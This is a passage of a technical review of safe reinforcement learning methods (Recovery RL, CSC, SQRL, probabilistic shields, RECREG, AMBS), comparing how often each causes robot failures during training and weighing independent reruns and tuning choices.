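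For this reason, the counts in the paper's supplement matter more than the ratio, but the supplement plots them only as curves, without totals. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task, and where another method had fewer failures, Recovery RL had more successes. On Object Extraction, the model-based version of Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest failures. Another method had clearly more successes only on the variant of that task with a moving obstacle. In general, the earlier methods completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but failed much more often along the way.

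In a preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave a range of 2 to 80 times, based on three seeds. The upper end fell to 20 in the final version, which used ten seeds. They also raised the threshold for Navigation 2 from 0.1 to 0.2 between versions, so the additional seeds may not be the only reason for the drop. Three seeds were probably too few to support a figure like 80, since one collision can halve the ratio.

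The robot experiment used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive and delicate arms. The robot had to use camera images to move the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times that of the next best method. This estimate is rough because each method had only three runs, and the experiment compared Recovery RL only with plain SAC and Lagrangian relaxation.

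The preprint's figure for the robot was 12, on a different task in which the instrument had to stay out of an invisible zone. That experiment moved to the supplement in the final version. The two figures suggest that Recovery RL has an advantage on real hardware, but that its size varies a lot between tasks.

### Where performance dropped

The model-free version did about as well as the model-based one in navigation but much worse on both Object Extraction tasks, where it lost its clear lead over the earlier methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. This is plausible because the planner adds up critic values over several predicted states, so one wrong value matters less. The model-free policy is trained to find the action with the lowest critic value, which may be low only because the critic is wrong.

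Planning is not always the better choice. Li and colleagues replaced their recovery policy, a network trained on demonstrations of successful recoveries, with planning in a learned model. Failures rose on all four of their simulated tasks, by between 11% and 130%. Thananjeyan and colleagues' network had only the critic's estimates to guide it, so the demonstrations may explain much of the difference between the two results.

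Thananjeyan and colleagues also removed parts of Recovery RL one at a time on Object Extraction. Performance fell sharply without pre-training on the recorded data. It fell much less when they kept the pre-training but stopped the critic and recovery policy from learning any further. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from the recorded data rather than from what the critic and recovery policy learned during training. Because the pre-training of both was removed together, the separate contribution of each is unknown from this test.

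Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of the 20,000 in the main experiment, and got clearly worse only with fewer than 1,000. Of the 20,000 transitions, 363 contained a violation, so a random selection of 1,000 would contain about 18. But this result comes from one task, where all failures look much alike. A robot that can fail in many different ways would probably need more examples.

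### Do the recorded failures count?

For each simulated task, the recordings contained between 363 and 3,466 transitions with violations, all of which the published ratios exclude. How much this exclusion favours Recovery RL depends on the size of the recordings.

Suppose Recovery RL has 20 failures during training and Lagrangian relaxation has 150, with 500 successes each. Recovery RL's ratio is then 7.2 times as high. Adding 363 recorded failures to both methods keeps the difference at 130 failures, but Recovery RL's ratio is then only 1.3 times as high. With only 18 recorded failures, it would still be 4.3 times as high. The reward penalty learned without recordings, so it could even rank ahead of Recovery RL. If it had 250 failures during training, that would be fewer than Recovery RL's total of 383.

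Thananjeyan and colleagues reply that a person can supervise the recording and keep the failures mild. Their example in the preprint is tipping a glass over gently, so that the robot need not learn by knocking it off the table. They add that the recordings need not come from the same task, so a robot could also reuse accidents from its earlier work. The effort of collecting one set of recordings would then be spread over several tasks.

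This reply is convincing where mild failures are as informative as severe ones. Tilting a block by 15 degrees counts as a violation whether or not anything breaks, so recordings of gentle failures are enough. The reply is less convincing for a legged robot, which can hardly provide examples of falls without actually falling. The simulated experiments do not test the argument, because toppling a block does no damage in a simulator. The robot experiments come closer, because Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered the surgical robot towards obstacles. Collecting 10,000 transitions for the task in the preprint took about three hours.

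Later methods of this kind still depend on recorded failures. *MESA* (2021) trains the safety critic on recordings from other environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, but it also uses recordings from the new one. Li and colleagues steered a real robot arm into failures by remote control. Collecting all their demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task, and their failure counts cover only the training that followed.

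In Shithil and Liu's experiment, a real robot arm had to plug in a USB connector. Their method averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session, compared with 56 for the same learning algorithm without recovery. But they also used 50 failed runs to set the thresholds, in addition to the failures from which the critic learned. If those 50 runs took place on the robot, they outnumber the 41 unsafe events that recovery prevented in an average session. In that case, the method would reduce the total number of failures only if the robot used the recordings for more than one session.

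## Do safety critics keep their advantage when other researchers rerun them?

Safety critics keep only part of their advantage when other researchers rerun them. When another group gave Recovery RL recorded failures to learn from, it had far fewer failures in training than a Lagrangian method. Without such recordings, it had more unsafe steps than a Lagrangian method on most tasks. Most reruns come from researchers introducing a rival method, and several changed Recovery RL in ways that could explain its worse results. Hardly anyone has rerun CSC.

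### SafeRL-Kit: driving and other tasks

In *SafeRL-Kit*, Linrui Zhang, Qin Zhang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt Recovery RL and several rivals on TD3, which, like SAC, reuses stored experience. They trained each method with five seeds on two driving tasks. In one, a race car earns reward for driving forward but should stay below 1.5 metres per second. By the end of training, Recovery RL exceeded the limit on an average of 187 of the 500 steps in an episode, compared with 7 for the Lagrangian method. Their cost rates over all of training were 0.43 and 0.06, respectively. Recovery RL had a slightly higher return (624 against 566), but speeding would be expected to raise the return on this task.

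In the other task, a car has to reach markers in simulated traffic without hitting anything or leaving the road. Recovery RL had the highest success rate (78%) but also the most unsafe steps per episode (14, compared with 9 for the Lagrangian method).

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, extends the comparison to six tasks, again with five seeds. Each cell below gives the cost rate in training as a percentage, followed by the final return. For the arm and the car, the return is evidently a success rate.

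| Task | Recovery RL | Lagrangian method | Safety layer | Plain TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant with a speed limit | 8.3% / 966 | 8.0% / 897 | 8.0% / 936 | 62.6% / 1,382 |
| Pole on a cart | 16.6% / 204 | 9.1% / 232 | 18.3% / 223 | 20.0% / 238 |
| Quadrotor on a set path | 25.1% / 229 | 12.2% / 241 | 39.4% / 206 | 42.2% / 249 |
| Safety Gym's Goal task with Point | 6.4% / 12.2 | 4.3% / 12.3 | 5.8% / 13.6 | 12.8% / 13.7 |
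| Robot arm pushing a cube | 6.2% / 0.89 | 10.4% / 0.77 | 12.9% / 0.55 | 12.4% / 0.16 |
| Driving in traffic | 5.4% / 0.78 | 2.3% / 0.74 | 4.0% / 0.73 | 6.2% / 0.80 |

After unit conversion, the driving results match those in the first paper for every method, so the two papers almost certainly report the same runs and count as one test of that task.

Linrui Zhang and colleagues conclude that Recovery RL is comparatively ineffective. Their own table is kinder to it than that. The Lagrangian method had a clearly lower cost rate on four tasks, the two were level with the ant, and Recovery RL was safer with the robot arm. It also pushed the cube to its target more often. That task is the closest of the six to the block-handling tasks in Recovery RL's original experiments. (The table gives the safety layer and the Lagrangian method exactly the same final cost with the arm, down to the margin of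 error, so one of those entries may be a copying mistake. Their cost rates in training differ.)

The safety layer did worst, and it achieved almost nothing with the quadrotor. The group attributes this to the layer's linear cost model and one-step lookahead.

USL, the group's own method, had a cost rate between 0.6% and 5.4% on the ant, pole, quadrotor, arm and driving tasks, lower than both Recovery RL and the Lagrangian method on all five. It corrects each action in up to 20 small steps that lower the predicted cost, and it also penalises the policy during training by

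κ · max(0, Q(s,a) − δ)

where Q is the cost critic's estimate, δ is the limit and κ is a fixed weight of 5. The penalty does most of the work. With the ant, the final policy was unsafe on 0.6% of steps with both parts, on 5% with the penalty alone and on 39% with the corrections alone. Correcting actions one at a time is evidently a poor substitute for a policy that has learned to avoid danger itself.

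### Could the changes explain Recovery RL's losses?

SafeRL-Kit's version of Recovery RL differs from the original in several ways, and the most damaging may be that episodes continue after a violation. In the original experiments, a violation ends the episode. Linrui Zhang and colleagues dropped that rule because they found that cars could hardly learn to drive under it. But they kept the critic's recursion, including the factor (1 − c) that stops counting at the first violation, because this factor caps the critic's values at 1.

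Suppose the race car is going at 1.8 metres per second and can slow down by 0.1 per step. Braking and accelerating both leave it above the limit on the next step, so both have a critic value of 1. The recovery policy learns to choose the action with the lowest critic value, so its training does not favour braking here. The Lagrangian method's critic adds up future costs instead. Braking would have a value of about 2, for the two unsafe steps still to come, while staying above the limit would have a value approaching 100. This flaw in the recovery policy's critic could explain why Recovery RL spent over a third of each episode speeding. The flaw matters less where a single action can end the violation.

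SafeRL-Kit also left out the recorded failures. In their place it has a warm-up stage, the first fifth of training, in which the safety critic learns but cannot intervene. The cost rate includes those steps, and for driving this may account for most of the gap. Plain TD3 finished with 3.8% unsafe steps and averaged 6.2% over training. If it was at its final rate for the last four fifths, its rate in the first fifth was

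(6.2 − 0.8 × 3.8) / 0.2 ≈ 16%

Recovery RL's cost rate averaged 5.4% and finished at 2.8%, for which the same calculation also gives 16%. Recovery RL may therefore have driven like plain TD3 until the warm-up ended. If it had kept its final rate throughout, its cost rate would have been close to the Lagrangian method's 2.3%.

The warm-up alone does not explain the quadrotor result. If Recovery RL was unsafe on 42% of warm-up steps, which is plain TD3's average rate, the warm-up would account for about 8 percentage points of its 25% overall rate. Recovery RL would still be unsafe on about 21% of the remaining steps, compared with the Lagrangian method's average of 12% over the whole run.

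The group used a danger discount of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1 for every task. With these settings, recovery starts 229 steps before a certain violation, compared with two to eight steps in the original experiments, so the critic may have rated far too many states as dangerous. The group deliberately kept the settings fixed to find out which methods work without adjustment for each task. That is a reasonable question, but Recovery RL had tuned both settings for each task. The group also tested how sensitive the Lagrangian methods and its own methods were to their settings, but did not do so for Recovery RL. The criticism that Recovery RL was under-tuned is therefore fair, at least if the result is read as a measure of its best performance.

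### Safety Gym with recorded failures

An unrelated group kept most of what SafeRL-Kit had removed. Xiao Zhang, Hai Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, ended each Safety Gym episode at the first unsafe step and pre-trained Recovery RL on two million recorded transitions. Their Lagrangian rival was WCSAC, short for worst-case soft actor-critic, which maximises

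J − λ · (CVaR − ε)

J is the expected return, λ is a multiplier and ε is the limit. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average cost over a set share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. If a policy has a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others, the worst tenth averages 250, while the overall average is 25. If a failure ends the episode, a 2% chance of failure counts as 20% under CVaR, ignoring discounting, because failures make up a fifth of the worst tenth.

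The next table gives the final return, followed by the number of failures in training. DEA-RRL is the group's own method. The paper does not state the number of seeds.

| Task | Plain SAC | WCSAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StaticEnv | 2.8 / 1,642 | 2.9 / 1,453 | 2.8 / 311 | 2.9 / 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 / 3,330 | 19.0 / 1,451 | 7.5 / 92 | 20.8 / 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 / 12,375 | 7.8 / 5,739 | 1.2 / 408 | 14.1 / 236 |
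| CarGoal1 | 16.7 / 14,850 | 18.7 / 6,199 | 1.8 / 1,006 | 15.4 / 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 / 31,450 | 1.1 / 10,825 | 7.0 / 546 | 7.0 / 706 |

Recovery RL had 79% to 95% fewer failures than WCSAC. This is the best independent evidence that a safety critic with a recovery policy can make training safer than a Lagrangian method. But Recovery RL learned almost nothing on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, which probably lowered its failure count.

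Recovery RL's count also leaves out the failures in its recordings, whereas WCSAC used no recordings. Half of the recordings came from training plain SAC, which produces many failures. If the recordings for PointGoal1 contain half as many failures as the SAC run in the table, Recovery RL's total is about 6,600, more than WCSAC's 5,739.

Xiao Zhang and colleagues attribute the low returns to how Recovery RL trains its critic. They say the critic estimates how dangerous an action is if the task policy chooses every action after it. During pre-training, the task policy hasn't learned anything yet, so nearly everything looks dangerous. They compare it to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are deadly. More experience would correct the estimate, but the filter keeps the agent away from the places where it could get it.

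Their remedy is a critic that estimates the risk of failure if the recovery policy takes over after the current action. Ideally, it rates an action as dangerous only if the action leads to a dead end, a state from which no policy can avoid failure.

In one test, each pre-trained filter was attached to policies that plain SAC had already trained. On PointGoal1, Recovery RL's filter intervened on 55% of steps, with a return of 5.5, while DEA-RRL's filter intervened on 28%, with a return of 10.6. Because the task policy was already competent, the interventions reflect an overcautious filter rather than a reckless policy.

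The explanation is probably right but incomplete, because DEA-RRL also freezes the critic and the recovery policy after pre-training and uses a form of regression that does not rely on the values of actions missing from the recordings. When the group changed only which policy Recovery RL's critic evaluates, Recovery RL became less cautious but still intervened often and earned little reward.

Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for Recovery RL's weaker result here than in SafeRL-Kit. The group adjusted the thresholds of Recovery RL and DEA-RRL to make them about equally safe, and also compared them at several equal thresholds. At each of these, DEA-RRL was similarly safe and earned far more reward. DEA-RRL is also a safety critic, so this result is not evidence against safety critics in general.

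### A critic trained on random behaviour

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a critic trained on random actions worked well, which suggests that an untrained task policy doesn't necessarily make a critic useless. Their method, TU-Recovery, trains a critic on a random policy, then trains a recovery policy to keep that critic's values low, and only then starts on the task. In a navigation task built on Safety Gym, this version earned more reward and had a lower safety cost than a version whose critic evaluated the recovery policy.

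The two findings may be compatible. Around an obstacle, the random policy's critic gave values that fell evenly with distance, while the recovery policy's critic gave irregular values. A higher threshold can compensate for values that are too high everywhere, but no threshold can correct values that rank actions in the wrong order. The critic that Xiao Zhang and colleagues prefer is better in theory but seems harder to learn.

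Wang and colleagues' experiment is a weak test of safety critics against other methods. TU-Recovery had an average reward-to-cost ratio of 2.56 over five runs, compared with 1.32 for plain SAC. But they did not run Recovery RL or a Lagrangian method, and their figures exclude costs incurred before task training.

They did find a weakness that SafeRL-Kit also mentions. If an obstacle lies between the robot and its goal, the task policy drives the robot toward the goal, the recovery policy drives it back, and it can get stuck at the edge of the danger zone. To address this, they gave the task policy an extra reward for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's when danger is high. With recovery switched off after training, policies trained with this reward had an average cost of 4.3 or 5.8, depending on how the extra reward varied with danger. Without it, the cost was 8.0, and plain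 SAC's was 15.8, while returns hardly changed.

### The original code on running tasks

A rebuilt algorithm may fail because of a programming error. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, avoided this risk by running the original Recovery RL code, including its versions of SQRL, Lagrangian relaxation and RCPO, and used the model-free version of Recovery RL. The tasks were to make four simulated robots run forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. An episode ended if the robot fell or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground.

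Their own method, SMBPO, learns a model of the environment and practises on short imagined runs of 10 steps. It treats a failure as a state in which the agent stays forever and receives −C on every step. If every failure becomes unavoidable at most H steps before it happens, C has to satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.106. At exactly that value, an agent that earns the maximum reward for ten steps and then fails ends up with a discounted total of 0, the same as an agent that stays safe and never earns anything. Any larger C makes the safe choice better.

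With five seeds per method, SMBPO had a similar or better return than the older methods with a fraction of their failures. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the lead is hard to state. SMBPO also had the advantages of practising in a learned model, which reduces the number of real steps, and of consulting a function that recognises unsafe states, which lets it notice failures in imagined runs. The model alone does not explain the result, because the same algorithm without the penalty also learned quickly but failed more often.

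Recovery RL may have been at a disadvantage. Thomas and colleagues don't mention any recorded failures for these tasks, and in the original experiments, its performance on Object Extraction fell sharply without recorded failures.

The researchers followed the tuning procedure of Thananjeyan and colleagues. They first tuned the danger discount (0.5, 0.6 or 0.7) and threshold (0.2, 0.3 or 0.4) for Recovery RL on each task, then the other methods' penalty weights (1, 10, 100 or 1,000). With the chosen values, recovery starts one to three steps before a fall that is certain. No available combination gives more than four steps of warning, while SMBPO looks ahead ten. But the search never selected the highest discount, so there is no clear sign that Recovery RL needed an earlier warning.

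Thomas and colleagues probably tuned Lagrangian relaxation less well than SMBPO. Its best penalty weight was 1,000 on two tasks and 1 on the other two. Those values are the ends of the range they tried, so a better one may lie outside it. For SMBPO, which needed almost no tuning, they tried horizons of 5 and 10 and kept the better one for every task.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recovery RL and SQRL still appear as baselines, though often in altered form. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) again tests on the hopper, cheetah, ant and humanoid. Its method, SSkP, learned faster than Recovery RL and SMBPO on all of them except the cheetah, where the three were about equal. Its advantage was greater in reward than in safety, since its total violations on the cheetah, hopper and humanoid were only comparable to those of the best earlier method that learned the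 task.

Recovery RL appears to perform very poorly in *SafeExplorer*. Over ten seeds, a simulated ant trained with the paper's version of Recovery RL fell about 52,000 times, compared with 38,000 for plain PPO and 3,600 for PPO-Lagrangian. The HalfCheetah robot fell about 1,300 times with this version and 9 times with PPO-Lagrangian. Only Go1, a four-legged robot, fell less often with this version than with PPO-Lagrangian (1,753 falls against 12,859).

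But this version of Recovery RL has no safety critic. A fixed recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that the designers marked as safe. The version keeps only the rule that the task policy learns from the actions it proposes, and it applies that rule to PPO, which the rule does not suit. The set-up is fair for its purpose, which was to compare ways of learning from interventions with everything else held equal. The ant result also shows how much depends on the recovery policy. In a check on one trained policy per robot, the ant's recovery policy succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the other two robots.

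In the most recent test, Shithil and Liu trained a critic with SQRL's recursion and paired it with a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations, a combination closer to Recovery RL than to SQRL. They compared it with a version of SAC that penalises violations. In simulation, with five seeds, the combination had fewer unsafe events than SAC when the robot pulled a block out of a stack (220 against 281) and when it placed a nut on a peg (358 against 410). It also succeeded slightly more often on both tasks. With a real robot and a USB connector, the combination had 35 unsafe events and SAC had 37, too close to separate over three sessions each.

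Their own method, SEVI, reduced the three counts to 154, 310 and 15. SEVI also hands over control when its critic is uncertain about its estimate, and this rule accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without the uncertainty rule, its counts were 234, 360 and 32, about the same as with the SQRL-style critic.

### CSC is nearly untested

Thomas and colleagues considered CSC as a baseline, but its code had not been released. For the same reason, *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022), which introduces a shield called SPICE, compares SPICE with a reconstruction of CSC. The reconstruction, CSC-MBPO, trains a critic by conservative Q-learning and redraws actions until the critic accepts one.

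The reconstruction of CSC differs from SPICE only in its filter; both use a learned model and SAC. The original CSC uses neither, and it also penalises the policy with a multiplier. The experiment therefore compares the two filters fairly, but it cannot confirm or refute Bharadhwaj and colleagues' reported reduction in failures of up to 50%, which still rests on their own experiments.

### Who beat whom

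Whenever a group compared its own method with an earlier safety critic, its own method did better. The comparisons may still have been fair, since researchers seldom publish a method that loses. But a method that wins in its inventors' experiments may do worse elsewhere. USL was the safest method with the ant in SafeRL-Kit, but it struggled to learn safe behaviour with an ant in GUARD, whose creators had no stake in it. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and learning algorithms differed, but they do show that winning one comparison is weak evidence of a general advantage.

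Comparisons are therefore more informative when the testers developed neither method. The results of these comparisons may disagree because only some of the experiments used recorded failures. With recordings, a safety critic and a recovery policy had fewer failures than WCSAC and, in simulation, fewer unsafe events than penalised SAC. Without recordings, Recovery RL mostly did worse than the Lagrangian method. However, there are only three groups of experiments, and SafeRL-Kit's unchanged recursion could have produced the same pattern.

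| Test | Winner | Loser | Measure | Did the winner's authors run the test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linrui Zhang and colleagues, driving | Lagrangian method | Recovery RL | cost rate, 2 of 2 tasks | no |
| Linrui Zhang and colleagues, six tasks | Lagrangian method | Recovery RL | cost rate, 4 of 6 tasks | no |
| the same | Recovery RL | Lagrangian method | cost rate, robot arm | no |
| the same | USL | Recovery RL | cost rate, at least 5 of 6 tasks | yes |
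| Xiao Zhang and colleagues | Recovery RL | WCSAC | failures in training, 5 of 5 tasks | no |
| the same | WCSAC | Recovery RL | return, 4 of 5 tasks | no |
| the same | DEA-RRL | Recovery RL | failures in training, 4 of 5 tasks | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | TU-Recovery | plain SAC | reward-to-cost ratio | yes |
| Thomas and colleagues | SMBPO | Recovery RL, SQRL, Lagrangian relaxation, RCPO | return against total failures | yes |
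| *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* | SSkP | Recovery RL | speed of learning, 3 of 4 tasks | yes |
| *SafeExplorer* | SafeExplorer | Recovery RL without a critic | falls in training, 3 of 3 robots | yes |
| the same | PPO-Lagrangian | Recovery RL without a critic | falls in training, 2 of 3 robots | no |
| Shithil and Liu | SEVI | SQRL-style critic with recovery | unsafe events in training, 3 of 3 tasks | yes |
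| the same | SQRL-style critic with recovery | penalised SAC | unsafe events in training, 2 of 3 tasks | no |

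## How do safety critics compare with shields and with planning in a learned model?

A shield built on a known model of the environment can limit the risk of a violation from the first training step, which a safety critic cannot do if it starts with only a failure signal. But that model must cover everything that matters for safety. Other shields look ahead in a model that the agent learns. On Safety Gym, they had lower violation rates than a Lagrangian method but earned less reward. It is unclear whether they are also safer than safety critics, because the experiments compare them with Recovery RL only in small environments such as grid worlds, and never with CSC.

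### A shield with a risk allowance

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) sets a limit on the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state. Before training, the algorithm calculates the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from each state. The usual calculation approaches this number from below, so stopping it early would make states look safer than they are. The shield therefore uses an upper bound on the risk.

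Suppose the agent has a risk allowance of 5%. One action leads to a harmless state 90% of the time and to a slippery ledge 10% of the time, and on the ledge even the safest policy falls 20% of the time. The action's lowest achievable risk is 0.1 × 20% = 2%, so the shield permits it. The agent also decides how to split its allowance between the two states. It must assign the ledge an allowance of at least 20%, which leaves up to 3.3% for the harmless state, because 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 5%. If the agent's allowance were 1%, it could take this action at most half the time, and only if the alternative carried no risk.

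Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules, even an untrained one, stays within the original allowance. If the calculated risks are exact, the best such policy is also the best of all policies that stay within that allowance. CSC's theorem is also meant to limit the probability of a failure, but it gives no useful bound at the settings used in its experiments. The shield's bound is useful because it relies on a correct model instead of a critic's estimates.

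The model must contain every state that matters for safety and the exact probability of each transition between those states, but it can leave out everything else. In the Pacman task, for example, it covers the movements of the player and the ghost but not the coins, and still has more than 100,000 states. The other tasks, four grid worlds and managing a data buffer, have between 81 and 900 states. Safety Gym robots have continuous positions and speeds, so nobody could list their states this way.

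PPO with this shield stayed within the allowance for violations throughout training on every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, neither of which had the model. In the larger of the two "colour bomb" grid worlds, the allowance was 5% and training lasted 100,000 steps, or at least 400 episodes. An agent exactly at the limit would reach a bomb in about 20 of 400 episodes. If the agent first had to learn the transition probabilities by trial and error, it could also cause violations while learning them.

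### What the model is worth

RECREG lets researchers compare a known model with a critic while keeping most other things equal. Goodall and Belardinelli ran it with three sources of danger estimates: the true transition probabilities, probabilities estimated from the agent's experience, and a safety critic with no model. In each case, the filter estimates the risk of failure if a backup policy takes over from the next step.

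The table gives the return, followed by the share of episodes without a violation. It also includes the probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The figures for the two learned versions are averages over the last 100 episodes of ten runs.

| Task and safety target | Probabilistic shield, known model | RECREG, known model | RECREG, learned model | RECREG, safety critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
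| Media Streaming, 96% | −26.0 / 99.0% | −21.4 / 95.1% | −22.9 / 98.5% | −21.7 / 96.1% |
| Bridge Crossing, 95% | 0.93 / 97.8% | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 1.00 / 99.8% |
| Colour Bomb V2, 99% | 19.0 / 98.5% | 26.3 / 99.7% | 23.2 / 99.6% | 26.5 / 97.9% |
| Mini Pacman, 99% | 0.97 / 99.3% | 0.995 / 99.7% | 0.06 / 98.4% | 0.91 / 89.4% |

(For Colour Bomb V2, the paper gives the target as 99% in its results and as 97.5% in its description of the task. All four versions meet the lower figure.)

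The versions differ most on Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, far more than the other three tasks. With the true model, the agent nearly always collected the food and almost never met the ghost. With a learned model, it was nearly as safe but hardly ever reached the food. With a critic, it usually reached the food, but the ghost caught it in about one episode in ten. Danger was hardest to learn on this task, and the critic-based filter did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which had a return of 0.98 and 89.1% safe episodes.

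Knowing the model mattered much less on the smaller tasks. Across the nine tasks on which both learned versions ran, the critic was safer on four, the learned model on four, and they tied on one. The critic usually earned more reward. It was also much faster, because it only has to look up a value. On Mini Pacman, the critic ran at about 2,600 steps per second, while the learned model ran at about 250, or 27 when it estimated risk from 10,000 simulated futures.

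RECREG's guarantee for the learned model requires accurate estimates of the transition probabilities for every state and action, which is impractical. With the paper's error tolerance, the formula for Bridge Crossing requires about 38 billion visits to each state-action pair. This worst-case figure allows for jumps from any cell to any other. The agent moves only to neighbouring cells, so far less data is enough to get good results. But the evidence that the method works with less data comes from the experiments and not from the theorem, as it did with CSC.

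The probabilistic shield earned less reward than RECREG did with the same knowledge on all four tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the shield's larger set of choices, since the agent must learn how to divide its allowance as well as where to move. Both also worked on the probabilistic shield, so they were comparing two of their own methods.

### Recovery RL in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli also ran Recovery RL on these small tasks. They report that the older methods as a group reached the safety target less consistently than RECREG, and those that did often earned less reward. For Recovery RL, their explanation is that the critic evaluates the task and recovery policies together, so the filter can reject actions from which a good backup policy could still recover. They show Recovery RL's scores only in a bar chart.

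The thresholds set for Recovery RL in these experiments may be another reason. On Bridge Crossing, the agent is allowed to fall into lava in 5% of episodes, and an episode lasts up to 400 steps. Recovery RL's per-step threshold was 0.05/400 = 0.000125, while the original Recovery RL experiments used 0.3 for the simplest navigation task. The floor is slippery, and an agent in a cell next to the lava has about a 1% chance of sliding in. This exceeds the threshold, so Recovery RL must treat every such cell as too dangerous.

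RECREG uses its risk allowance more flexibly. It subtracts only the immediate risk of each step, so it can accept a 1% risk once and still have about 4% left for the rest of the episode. Goodall and Belardinelli themselves describe an equal split over all steps as typically too conservative. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using an allowance as well as two kinds of critic, and Recovery RL might have done better with RECREG's method.

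### Looking ahead in a learned model

For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning algorithm. It trains a world model, a network that compresses images and past actions into a state and predicts what will happen next. Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), an earlier method of theirs, adds a prediction of cost and uses simulated futures to check actions. DEEP-RECREG, the version of RECREG for such tasks, does the same. On each step, DEEP-RECREG works as follows:

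1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model simulates 512 futures that begin with this action and continue under the backup policy, for a total of 30 steps on Safety Gym.
3. The share of these futures with at least one violation is the estimated risk.
4. If the estimate is above 1%, the backup policy chooses the action instead.
5. The agent acts, and the result joins the data from which the world model learns.

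Both policies also train inside the world model, the task policy to gain reward and the backup policy to avoid cost. AMBS uses the same look-ahead, threshold and number of futures.

At these settings, the backup policy is triggered when at least six of the 512 futures are unsafe. Even with a perfect world model, an action with a true risk of 2% would pass about 6% of the time by chance, although it would produce about ten unsafe futures on average. The threshold also gives no guarantee for a whole episode, because a 1% threshold on each of 1,000 decisions adds up to 10, far more than any total risk that RECREG's proof could allow.

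DEEP-RECREG also has a cost critic, so calling it an alternative to critics would be misleading. The critic helps train the backup policy. In an optional extra step, it also evaluates the state at the end of each simulated future, and a future counts as unsafe if the critic's estimate is high enough. With the Safety Gym settings, a single violation raises the estimate to that level only if it is practically certain to occur within another 30 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli do not say whether they used this step in their experiments. AMBS evidently relies on a critic too, since it trains its backup policy with the same kind of algorithm.

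The model-based version of Recovery RL uses a critic to determine when to intervene and a planner to search a learned model for the safest sequence of actions. DEEP-RECREG instead simulates futures in its model to check actions and determine when to intervene. It then uses a trained network rather than a planner to choose the action.

### Results on Safety Gym and Seaquest

The Safety Gym experiments compare AMBS and DEEP-RECREG with two versions of DreamerV3, one without a safety method and one with an augmented Lagrangian (a Lagrangian method with an additional penalty term). All four learn from images, with five seeds each. Each cell gives the return and the violation rate.

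| Task | DreamerV3 | Augmented Lagrangian | AMBS | DEEP-RECREG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 / 0.056 | 19.1 / 0.011 | 16.7 / 0.0038 | 17.3 / 0.0050 |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6 / 0.188 | 12.7 / 0.034 | 6.4 / 0.013 | 7.9 / 0.021 |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 / 0.084 | 11.2 / 0.044 | 7.3 / 0.0055 | 7.6 / 0.0037 |

AMBS cut DreamerV3's violation rate by about 93% on all three tasks. It also reduced the return by a quarter on PointGoal1, 58% on CarGoal1 and 69% on PointGoal2, which has more obstacles. The augmented Lagrangian kept more of the return on every task but had 2.5 to 8 times as many violations as AMBS.

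The gap between the shields and plain DreamerV3 is far too large to be chance. The gap between AMBS and the augmented Lagrangian is less certain, because on PointGoal1 the standard error of the Lagrangian method's violation rate (0.009) is larger than the difference between the two methods' rates. The difference is in the same direction on all three tasks, so a real advantage is likely, but its size is uncertain. AMBS and DEEP-RECREG are too close to rank.

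Goodall and Belardinelli do not define the violation rate. If it is the share of unsafe steps, the average cost per episode on PointGoal1 was about 4 for AMBS and about 11 for the augmented Lagrangian, both well below the usual limit of 25. But the augmented Lagrangian had a limit of 1, so its average cost would have been 11 to 44 times that limit on the three tasks. They suggest that fluctuating penalties were responsible. They do not say how long training lasted or which part of it the figures cover, so the table cannot show how many violations occurred before the world model was accurate.

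The loss of reward can be avoided. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. One safety rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This rule depends on earlier events as well as the current image, so a small program counts the steps after a pickup and reports a violation if the submarine doesn't surface in time.

With this rule, AMBS had a return of 2,480 and 2.0 violations per 10,000 steps, if the rate again refers to steps. Plain DreamerV3 had about the same return (2,440) but 17.9 violations. DEEP-RECREG had a return of 2,700 with 2.5 violations. The augmented Lagrangian had about as few violations as AMBS (1.9), but its return was only 580.

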